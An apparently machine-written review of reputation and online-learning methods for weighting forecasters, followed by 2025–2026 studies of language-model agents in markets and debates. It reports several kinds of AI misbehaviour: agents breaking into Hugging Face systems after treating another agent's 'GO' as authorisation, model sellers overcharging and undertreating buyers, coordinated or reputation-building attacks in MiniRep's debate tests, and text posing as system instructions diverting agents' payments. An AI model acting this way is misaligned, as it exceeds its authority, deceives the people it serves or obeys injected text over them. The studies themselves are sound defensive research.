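Finally, the client has to know how every adviser would have done, including those it did not follow. This is easy if all of them submit forecasts and the client learns every outcome. It is harder if advisers charge for each forecast, or if the client never learns how the orders it didn't place would have turned out.

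### When the client sees only one adviser's result

In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Freeman and colleagues describe the standard solution, EXP3, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002. The client picks one adviser at random according to the shares and records a loss of zero for the others. It divides the chosen adviser's loss by the probability of picking that adviser, which makes its loss estimates correct on average. Chen and colleagues used the same correction for advice on decisions.

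These estimates vary a great deal, and the client has to try each adviser separately, so the regret now grows with √(TN ln N). A common form of the bound is √(2TN ln N), which gives 215 for ten advisers over 1,000 questions. With more than about a hundred advisers, the bound exceeds 1,000, which is the most the client could lose anyway. Sybil identities are therefore far more damaging to a client that consults one adviser at a time. Such a client should limit how many advisers it considers, or pay for several forecasts on some questions to compare advisers.

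### When advisers are sometimes silent

Some advisers, such as the specialist in electronics suppliers mentioned earlier, answer only some questions. The literature calls them sleeping experts. The client averages the forecasts it receives, scaling up the shares of the advisers who answered, and then scores each silent adviser as if it had forecast this average. The method described earlier scored silent advisers as if they had forecast the base rate.

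If C had been silent on the third supplier in the table, the client's forecast would have been 91% instead of 86%, and C's squared miss would have been recorded as the client's 0.83 instead of 0.49. Using the client's forecast as C's doesn't change the average, so the argument about the total weight still works. C's loss equals the client's whenever C is silent, so those questions cancel out when their total losses are compared. On the questions an adviser did answer, the client's total loss is therefore at most (ln N)/η higher than that adviser's. This lets the client rely on an electronics specialist for electronics and on someone else for steel.

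However, an adviser that never answers doesn't lose its share. If a fifth adviser stayed silent on all 90 suppliers, its share would never fall below its initial 20%, while C and D lost almost all of theirs. It could then give its first forecast on a very large order, favoring a supplier that pays it. The client can prevent this by giving newcomers a small starting share, or by ignoring an adviser's forecasts until it has answered enough questions.

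### Advisers that want more weight

If advisers get more business when they are given more weight, they will care about the formula that sets the weights. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) takes its main example from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and also published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose future work.

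In their model, each adviser reports whatever maximises its expected weight after the next outcome. They prove that honesty is always best exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. A factor of 1 − η × (squared miss) meets this condition, but one based on the plain miss, which FiveThirtyEight mainly relied on at the time, does not. Suppose one adviser believes that an event has a 49% chance and another is certain that it will happen. With plain misses, the first does best by reporting 0%. The client then sees two opposite forecasts of equal weight, although the advisers' beliefs clearly favour the event.

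Roughgarden and Schrijvers also calculated how much misreporting increases the loss of a client that has to answer yes or no and counts plain misses. If advisers are honest, the standard method keeps the client's total loss to at most about twice the best adviser's in the long run. If they misreport to gain weight, the client's loss can reach four times the best adviser's. Updating the weights with a proper rule called the spherical score gives advisers a reason to report honestly and limits the loss to about 3.4 times the best adviser's.

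A proper rule encourages advisers to be honest, but it rewards something other than a small average miss. An adviser that always says 50% has the same average miss as one that is always certain and right half the time, yet a proper rule gives the first more weight. The client can then follow the first adviser when it should not. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no method, even a randomised one, can make the average regret vanish for plain misses when advisers seek weight. A client that can choose how to measure its losses should therefore use squared misses.

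Freeman and colleagues also point out that advisers have a reason to misreport even under squared misses. Clients choose among advisers, so each adviser cares about its share of the total weight rather than the weight itself. Suppose three advisers say that a supplier will certainly fail, and a fourth thinks it has a 50% chance of delivering. If the supplier delivers, the other three lose a lot of weight, and each unit of the fourth adviser's weight then makes up a larger share of the total. The fourth adviser therefore gains by reporting a chance above 50%. With equal starting weights and an η of 0.5, its best report is about 56%.

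The false report raises the adviser's expected share only from 27.69% to 27.73%, so the temptation is small in this case. But an adviser that wants to maximize its share has to consider what the others will report, and the client can't be sure that the forecasts are honest.

#### A rule that keeps advisers honest

Freeman and colleagues remove the temptation with a rule they call Weighted-Score Update:

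new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

The average weights each adviser's loss by its old share. The rule works like a bet in which each adviser stakes a fraction η of its share on doing better than the average. Any share that one adviser loses goes to others, so the shares always add up to 1. An adviser's new share falls linearly with its own loss, at a rate that doesn't depend on the outcome or the other forecasts. So with a proper scoring rule, an adviser maximizes its expected share by reporting what it believes.

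If the four advisers start with equal shares of 25% and the second supplier in the table fails, the losses are 0.09 each for A and B, 0.49 for C and 0.90 for D. The average loss is 0.39. With η at 0.5, the shares of A and B rise to 28.8% each, while C's share falls to 23.8% and D's to 18.6%.

The regret is at most 2√(T ln N), or about 96 for ten advisers over 1,000 questions. That is nearly three times the earlier bound of 34, but both grow equally slowly with the number of advisers. Freeman and colleagues compared the methods on forecasts that FiveThirtyEight's readers made for two seasons of American football, with 267 games in each. They drew their groups of advisers from people who had forecast every game in a season, as 302 of the 15,702 participants did in the first. Their rule did almost exactly as well as a standard form of multiplicative weights. Hedge, the form that multiplies weights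 by e^(−η × loss), did better than both. All the methods received the same forecasts, so the comparison measures how much worse the honest rule performs on those forecasts, but not how much it gains by discouraging false reports.

An adviser may also plan several questions ahead, and the rule doesn't fully protect against that. Freeman and colleagues therefore propose ELF-X, which holds a lottery for every past question. Better forecasts have a higher chance of winning, and the client follows the adviser that has won most often, which makes honesty best even for an adviser that looks far ahead. But the lotteries add luck, and ELF-X did worse than the simpler rule in the football test, particularly with many advisers. Freeman and colleagues expect the simpler rule to be the better choice in practice, since misreporting gained advisers a negligible amount in the examples they studied. They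 also could not prove that ELF-X's average regret vanishes. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the problem of making regret vanish while keeping honesty best for advisers that plan ahead.

Keeping advisers honest adds more to the client's regret when the client sees only the chosen adviser's result. Freeman and colleagues' method for this case sometimes picks an adviser completely at random, which keeps the loss estimates from becoming too large. Its regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3) × (N ln N)^(1/3). For ten advisers, this bound exceeds T until the client has asked about 2,950 questions, so it guarantees nothing before then. In the football test, the method did only slightly worse than EXP3. But *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that in the worst case its regret grows with T^(2/3) however the client tunes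 it. This result does not rule out better methods.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed a method to counter shilling in systems that recommend films or products. Each rater starts with almost no influence and gains more only by improving the system's predictions.

For the supplier example, suppose the client starts from the base rate and takes the advisers in turn. Each adviser has a reputation R, and its influence β is R or 1, whichever is smaller. If the forecast so far is q and the adviser suggests p, the client moves to

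(1 − β)q + βp

Once the outcome is known, the adviser's reputation changes by

β × (squared miss of q − squared miss of p)

Suppose A has a reputation of 0.1 and suggests 90% when the forecast is 70%. The client moves to 72%. If the parts arrive on time, the squared errors are 0.09 for the 70% forecast and 0.01 for A's suggestion, and A's reputation rises to 0.108. If they don't, A's reputation falls to 0.068.

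An adviser can never lose more reputation than it has, and moving the forecast never harms the client by more than the adviser's reputation falls. An adviser's net damage over any number of questions is therefore at most its starting reputation. If a controller registers 1,000 Sybil identities that start at 0.001 each, together they can add at most 1 to the client's total squared miss, the same as one completely wrong forecast. A controller can still build up influence with good forecasts and then use it to mislead, but the harm can exceed the earlier improvement by at most the identities' total starting reputation.

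With this protection, the client at first ignores most of what honest advisers know. A's forecasts improve on the base rate by enough, on average, to raise its reputation by about 5% per supplier. At that rate, A would need about 144 suppliers to get from a starting reputation of 0.001 to full influence, and after the client's 90 suppliers it would have reached only about 0.07. Starting from 0.01 would take 96 suppliers, but the same 1,000 Sybil identities could then do ten times as much damage. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of Sybil identities the client wants to withstand.

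Some such loss is unavoidable. In a result published in 2008, Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender that withstands n shills must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater, according to a summary by IGERT, a US training programme for graduate researchers.

A dishonest adviser could exploit two gaps in the bound. If B sees A's forecasts and submits them first, B gains the reputation for improvements that A would have provided, and can later use it to mislead the client. And if every question counts equally, an adviser can build a reputation on small orders and then lie about a large one. The client can close the second gap by multiplying each change in reputation by the size of the order, scaled so that the largest possible order counts as 1, but honest advisers would then gain influence even more slowly.

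Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, obtain some protection without tracking individual raters. They consider recommenders whose predictions are a mixture of what the honest ratings suggest and what the manipulated ones suggest. The system doesn't know which ratings are which, but as a user rates more products, the mixture shifts towards whatever has predicted that user's tastes best. If manipulators supply a share r of the ratings and the user has rated n products, the average distortion is at most

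(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

In one example, a recommendation system that would be right 80% of the time without manipulation receives 10% of its ratings from manipulators. It can stay right at least 75% of the time if each user rates 21 products before getting recommendations. If half the ratings came from manipulators, each user would need to rate about 139 products by the same calculation. In tests on Netflix ratings, manipulation affected methods of this kind much less than methods that simply find the most similar users. However, the bound applies to the average over all products, so a manipulator promoting just one could still succeed.

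### When clients rarely meet the same adviser twice

A client can use these methods only if it can score the same advisers repeatedly, but in a large market it may use each adviser only once or twice. Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) deals with a community whose members pool their experience and may never have met before.

In each round, two of N users have an opportunity to interact, and do so only if both agree. Each then learns only its own gain or loss, which lies between −ρ and ρ. In Christiano's example, members of a community can do one another favours. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains slightly more than 1 on average, but often nothing. If Bob says he got nothing from Alice's favour, others can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice never did it, or he is lying.

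A central planner keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users should interact, starting at 1 for every pair. After each result, a learning algorithm slightly adjusts the whole table. It can raise the probabilities within a group of users and lower those between that group and outsiders. No probability reaches zero, so the planner keeps learning about users it distrusts. The method also works when only one side has anything to gain or lose, so the users could be clients making decisions about advisers.

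After T rounds, the honest users together do almost as well as if they had known one another from the start and dealt only with each other. The shortfall is at most proportional to

ρ × (NT²)^(1/3)

This holds for every group that follows the protocol, even if most users are dishonest and coordinate their attacks. Clients with different needs can therefore share one system, and each group does nearly as well as it would alone. If each user has k opportunities on average, the shortfall per user is proportional to ρk^(2/3) and doesn't depend on the size of the community. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the shortfall below an amount proportional to ρk^(1/2), because honest users have to go through enough bad interactions to recognise the dishonest ones.

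Ignoring the constant factor, a user with 1,000 opportunities loses about 100ρ, or a tenth of ρ per opportunity. If only a tenth of the users are honest, the loss per honest user is ten times as high, and a user needs a million opportunities to bring it back to a tenth of ρ per opportunity. Christiano estimates that the protocol might need tens of thousands of interactions per user under plausible conditions, though better bounds could reduce that to hundreds.

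The protocol also needs verifiable identities, a shared source of random numbers, and results that everyone can see before the next interaction begins. Its computation is heavy and centralised. A client can use the protocol to decide whether to use a proposed adviser, but not to find the best of several hundred. Christiano acknowledges that the limit on damage per identity is too loose to discourage Sybil attacks. Requiring a deposit from every newcomer might solve this. An honest user can also gain by reporting a smaller benefit than it received, so the guarantee holds only for users that follow the protocol anyway.

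### MiniRep

In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply reputation to multi-agent debate. In such a debate, several language-model agents answer the same question and may revise their answers after seeing the others', and the answers are then combined. Weighting the agents only by their past performance is dangerous if some of them are waiting for an opportunity to mislead the group. For example, if three agents have earned a weight of 5 each and seven others a weight of 2 each, the three can outvote the seven by 15 to 14 with the same wrong answer.

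MiniRep therefore checks the answers before combining them. It measures how well each answer agrees with the others, grouping agents that run on the same model so that they don't count as independent. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters judges whether the answer looks correct, and another program checks for signs of manipulation. These signals raise or lower the weight each agent has earned in the past. MiniRep then limits the influence of each group, selects some of the agents, and combines their answers by weight. Afterwards it uses the same signals to update the agents' records.

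Unlike multiplicative weights, MiniRep never uses the right answer, so it can work where no outcome will be known. But it has the weakness of peer prediction. If most agents and the small judge make the same mistake, those agents gain reputation.

The tests covered seven attacks in three broad classes. In the first, dishonest agents coordinated on a wrong answer, sometimes with different arguments for it. In the second, they answered honestly until they had good reputations and then attacked. In the third, they made a small but important change to an otherwise honest answer. Each test had ten agents, up to three of them dishonest, and MiniRep combined the answers of seven of them. Zhang and colleagues varied which models the agents ran on and which agents were dishonest, which gave 112 attack conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks.

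MiniRep was compared with seven other methods. Three were simple: a majority vote, a vote among seven agents chosen at random, and a vote weighted by a single score for past quality. The other four were reputation systems: EigenTrust, the Beta score, TrueSkill (a rating system for online games) and Babylon. The table shows MiniRep's average score in each case, in per cent, next to that of the best of the other seven.

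| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other method | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Naming the emotions in a text, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Naming the emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep had a clear lead only in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of the 112 attack conditions, including all 28 with seven agents on stronger models and three on weaker ones. In programming tests with the same mix of models, against agents that first built a reputation, it beat the best other method in five of eight conditions and tied in two. But its lead in those five was only one to three percentage points, or one to three of the 100 tasks.

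Zhang and colleagues report averages without tests of statistical significance. The 112 conditions also reuse the same 100 tasks and many of the same answers, so they are far from 112 independent results. All methods combined the same stored answers, without rounds of debate, so the experiment can't show what happens when a dishonest agent persuades honest ones.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from reputation. All the methods that keep a history received the same feedback after each task, but only MiniRep examined the current answers before combining them. Without an attack, a simple majority vote was the best of the other methods in mathematics, so none of the four other reputation systems improved on it. Much of MiniRep's advantage may therefore come from the small judge. A client could test this by adding the same judge to a majority vote.

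## How language-model agents respond to trust signals

A client can use the methods described so far to decide how much weight to give a rating, a record or a forecast. In experiments since 2025, however, clients that run on language models have often failed to apply that weight when they choose. They keep buying from sellers that have cheated them, accept the first offer they receive, and follow advice that they would rate as harmful if asked.

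### Markets where the seller knows more

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, by Erlei and Meub, puts four sellers and four buyers in a market. All run on GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets $1.60. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

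Erlei and Meub first ran 50 single-round markets of each type, in which reputation could have no effect. Without any rules, sellers with no stated goal and sellers told to maximise their own income always planned to cheat, and the buyers stayed out of the market. When a liability rule forced sellers to solve every problem, all the buyers entered, though sellers still overcharged when they could.

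Letting buyers see which treatment they received worked less well. Sellers with no stated goal charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, making $2 on the first and $1 on the second. Buyers should therefore have expected the cheap treatment, which solves the problem half the time and would leave them with an average gain of $5 − $4 = $1. All the buyers bought, even though staying out paid $1.60.

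The next experiment ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets of each type. In the markets with reputation, sellers kept a fixed name, so a buyer could avoid one that had cheated it. Nobody published ratings, so each buyer knew only its own history. The table shows the total income of all eight agents. They could have earned at most $384, and would have earned $102 if every buyer had stayed out.

| Sellers' goal | Buyers see the treatment | Without reputation | With reputation |
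|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | no | $234 | $322 |
| None stated | yes | $129 | $242 |
| Own income | no | $244 | $155 |
| Own income | yes | $158 | $201 |

Reputation raised total income in three cases and lowered it in the fourth, where buyers' income fell from $160 to $55, about half of what they would have had by staying out. These buyers could recognise every seller, and an unsolved problem showed them that they had paid for nothing, but they kept buying as long as prices were low.

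Reputation did little to stop language-model sellers from cheating. When sellers had no stated goal and buyers could not see which treatment they received, reputation reduced undertreatment, meaning use of the cheap treatment for a big problem, from 99.8% to 86.7%, but overcharging rose from 62% to 100%. Sellers whose stated goal was only their own income undertreated every time. When people played the same game in an experiment published in 2011, reputation lowered undertreatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%.

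The sellers' instructions mattered far more. When Erlei and Meub told GPT-5.1 to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, it undertreated at most 5% of the time. But a client can't see a seller's instructions, and whoever controls the seller may prefer to give it different ones.

The sellers' cheating is not very surprising, and is easier to excuse than the buyers' behaviour, because everyone knew the game would end after round 16. A selfish seller has no reputation to protect in the last round, so buyers should expect it to cheat then, however it behaved in round 15. It therefore has no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

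Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, gave buyers public ratings instead. Their sellers chose both the true and the advertised quality of a product, and buyers saw how many good and bad ratings each seller had. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented quality. They did so less when they could back a claim with a stake, which they would lose to any buyer who successfully challenged it. Suppose a good product sells for $10 and a bad one costs $2 to make. Passing off the bad one as good earns $8, but with a stake of $9, a successful challenge turns this into a loss of $1. Stakes can work even if buyers interpret ratings poorly, but somebody has to be able to check the claim easily, which is often impossible with advice.

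### Choosing among sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which assistant agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025 and ran each experiment five times. The assistants' strongest bias was towards the first offer they received, which they accepted 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some tests. GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time.

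Taking the first offer saves time and does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But the assistants also made worse choices when a search returned more businesses. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that more results brought in poor early offers, which the assistants then accepted. In a market for advice, taking the first offer would favor an adviser that guesses over one like A, which investigates before it answers.

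The order of the search results mattered less. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often. But Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the last one listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% of the time for contractors.

The researchers also had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as a mention in the Michelin guide or 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more often. Text posing as system instructions often diverted all the payments these three models made. However, an agent that ignored every credential would also have passed the test. To show that a model can use credentials well, the experiment would have needed some true ones that the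 agent could verify.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah and colleagues, estimated how much each feature of a product page affected an agent's choice. In runs from September 2025, a rating 0.1 stars higher multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 1.8, and a price 10% higher reduced the odds by 17%. An "Overall Pick" label multiplied the odds by 9, as much as a rating 0.38 stars higher would. A "Sponsored" label, which marks products whose sellers paid for their placement, reduced the odds by 20%. A similar label on D's forecasts would in principle help a client, but D would have to disclose the payments.

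A place in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.9, compared with 1.4 the month before. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced this factor to 1.5. Also telling it to put price first cut the effect of the "Overall Pick" label from a factor of 9 to 1.3, but made the agent pay much less attention to ratings, so that an extra 0.1 stars raised the odds by only 16%.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports similar problems when agents choose tools from a public directory. The experiments compared pairs of listings that differed in one respect, such as added praise or an added verifiable specification. Agents gave the specification no more weight than phrases like "world-class". When a listing stated a numerical limit in prose and put praise next to it, agents became more likely to choose a tool that could not do the job. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour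 of only one of the five models.

### Following other agents

An agent may also learn what other agents think before it answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models from 2024 answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The researchers repeated every test three times.

| Model | Dropped a right answer when all six peers gave the same wrong one | Corrected a wrong answer when all six peers were right |
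|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18% | 5% |
| All four | 63% | 52% |

For comparison, Qu and colleagues used a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and each of the others gave a different wrong one. The models dropped 16% of their right answers and corrected 33% of their wrong ones. Unanimous peers caused more changes than this mixed group did, raising harmful changes by 47 percentage points and helpful ones by only 19. The researchers conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

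Part of this gap comes from the comparison group, where the right answer already had more votes than any other. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. The other three models followed wrong peers more often than right ones, but the questions they initially got wrong were probably harder. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the peers gave no reasons, which might have helped more with corrections.

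Following six peers that agree can be sensible if the peers are accurate and independent. The models in this experiment had no information about their peers' accuracy or independence, so the results show how readily the models conform but not whether they would use such information.

Some models react to information about peers that has nothing to do with accuracy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on nine sets of questions, with seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models gave up their own judgement for that answer.

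| Description of the seven peers | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Same colour group as the model, with no stated meaning | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not "safety-aligned" | 6.2% |

The difference between human peers and peers without a description may be due to chance. The "safety-aligned" label had a large effect, although nobody had verified it and a safe model isn't necessarily better at answering science questions. A controller could give its Sybil identities this label for free.

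Soffer and colleagues then added a peer with the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, one such ally cut the share of people following a wrong majority from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference to the models. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally did not, the models followed the wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity to 6.7% when peers had no group labels, and removed most of the group effects.

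In Qu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes of answer when all the peers were wrong, but not when the peers disagreed with one another. Having a model reflect on and revise its answer mainly made it less likely to change that answer, which also prevented useful corrections.

#### Peers with a record

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families a history of earlier rounds with the same peers, and varied how often those peers had agreed with the model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model they tested.

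| | Peers had never agreed with it | Peers had always agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its right answer against a plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Corrected its wrong answer when peers gave the right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

The model took the record into account, but peers that had disagreed with it in every earlier round still persuaded it to abandon nearly a third of its correct answers. A history of agreement made the model 13.5 points easier to mislead but only 5.4 points easier to correct. Past agreement is an unreliable guide to accuracy in any case, because an adviser with no knowledge of the subject could build a perfect record by repeating the client's opinions.

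A fairer test would tell the model how accurate each adviser is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with two-choice questions about latitude. A model that is 75.6% sure of its answer has odds of about 3.1 to 1. If an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds should fall by a factor of 7/3, which leaves the model 57% sure. With a 90% accurate adviser, the model should be only 26% sure and switch its answer. With a 50% accurate adviser, its confidence should not change. Compared with this standard, models were too confident in their first answers and lost too much confidence when an adviser contradicted them.

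Agents can also share records with one another. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) proposes RepuNet, a system to keep language-model agents cooperating. Each agent stores its opinion of the others and what it believes they think of it. It updates both after direct encounters and after gossip, and these opinions affect which agents deal with each other. Gossip would have given Erlei and Meub's buyers the warnings from other buyers that they lacked, but it can also make one incident look like several when different agents repeat it.

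### Reading a signal and acting on it

An agent that follows bad advice may not have recognised that it was bad, or may have recognised this and followed it anyway. Most of these experiments recorded only the final choice, so we can't determine which happened. The agents in *Advertising to Agents* probably misread the listings, since they chose tools that could not do the job. Erlei and Meub's buyers may have misunderstood the sellers' incentives, or understood them but given too much weight to a low price.

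*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026 with an adviser instructed either to help or to mislead them. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They had to find a safe download among dangerous websites (4 tasks), pick the best offer among real online listings that included a scam (10 tasks), and choose the code change that fixed a security hole (10 tasks). The adviser was GPT-5, which was given the right answers.

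Without advice, the models solved 71% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice lowered it to 31%. Models that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. Bad advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 75 percentage points on the websites but only 10 on the code.

Robinson and colleagues then asked each model to rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was 0.54 for good advice and −0.47 for bad advice, and all six models could tell the two apart. The models evidently could judge the advice but often didn't use that ability when choosing. With only 24 tasks, the figures for individual models are rough, but the overall effect is very large.

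A related failure may have contributed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Robinson and colleagues recount, one agent had reasoned that it should not cause unauthorised harm. A second agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, although the second agent had no authority to approve running it.

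### Taking the decision out of the model

If a model can judge advice but doesn't act on its judgement, a separate program can make the final choice. Robinson and colleagues tested this with three separate queries to the model. In one, the model extracts the recommended action from the adviser's message. In another, it gives that action a rating v between −1 and 1, without seeing the adviser's words. In the last, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

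The program keeps an estimate λ of the chance that the adviser is helpful, starting at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability of seeing this rating from a helpful adviser, uses Bayes' rule to calculate a revised chance, and moves λ part of the way towards it:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (revised chance − λ)

If the model's own choice differs from the adviser's recommendation, the program follows the adviser only when λ is higher than the model's usual success rate without advice.

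They compared this with a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. The table adds their average improvements and losses to the results without protection. The last column assumes half the advisers are good and half are bad.

| | Bad advice | Good advice | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Separate program | 67% | 74% | 70% |
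| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The program protected the models much better than the warning did, especially on the code tasks, where the warning made almost no difference. But on these figures a client would have done about as well by ignoring every adviser. This is because, with the settings used, a positive rating v raises λ only to 0.5 + v²/4 after the first piece of advice. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone will follow that advice only if it rates the action above 0.89, and the average rating for good advice was 0.54. The program should be more useful to a client that does badly alone, or one that consults the same adviser many times.

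The program also relies on the model's own judgement instead of the adviser's past results. A client with settled forecasts could replace λ with a score based on outcomes, such as multiplicative weights, and let software choose the adviser before the model reads any advice. None of these experiments tested that. MiniRep, described earlier, calculates agents' weights in software, but bases them on agreement and a judge's opinion.

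*Advertising to Agents* suggests two related changes: directories should list capabilities and limits in separate fields, and should keep sales text away from the agent when it chooses. These changes would address misreading, while a separate program addresses the failure to act. The recommendations are based on the experiments, but the experiments did not test them.

Showing how much evidence lies behind a score, as Cairn does with its confidence figure, would also make sense. Lei and colleagues displayed the numbers of good and bad ratings but did not compare this with showing only an average. An experiment could offer agents one adviser with a single good rating and another with 80 good ratings out of 100, and test whether they choose the first less often when they see these numbers than when they see only the averages. Until somebody tests this, a client's software can lower the scores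 that rest on few ratings, so the model doesn't have to allow for the uncertainty itself.

Randomising the order of options stops any seller from benefiting permanently from a good position, but it does not make the agent choose better. An agent that always takes the first of three offers would pick the best one only a third of the time if the order were random. Shuffling the search results would also do little about first-offer bias, because the fastest seller would still answer first. The marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and release them together. The client could then show them to the model several times in different orders and take the most frequent choice, though this would use more computing time. Researchers have varied the order of options to measure these biases, but none of these experiments tested whether holding or reshuffling the offers leads to better purchases.
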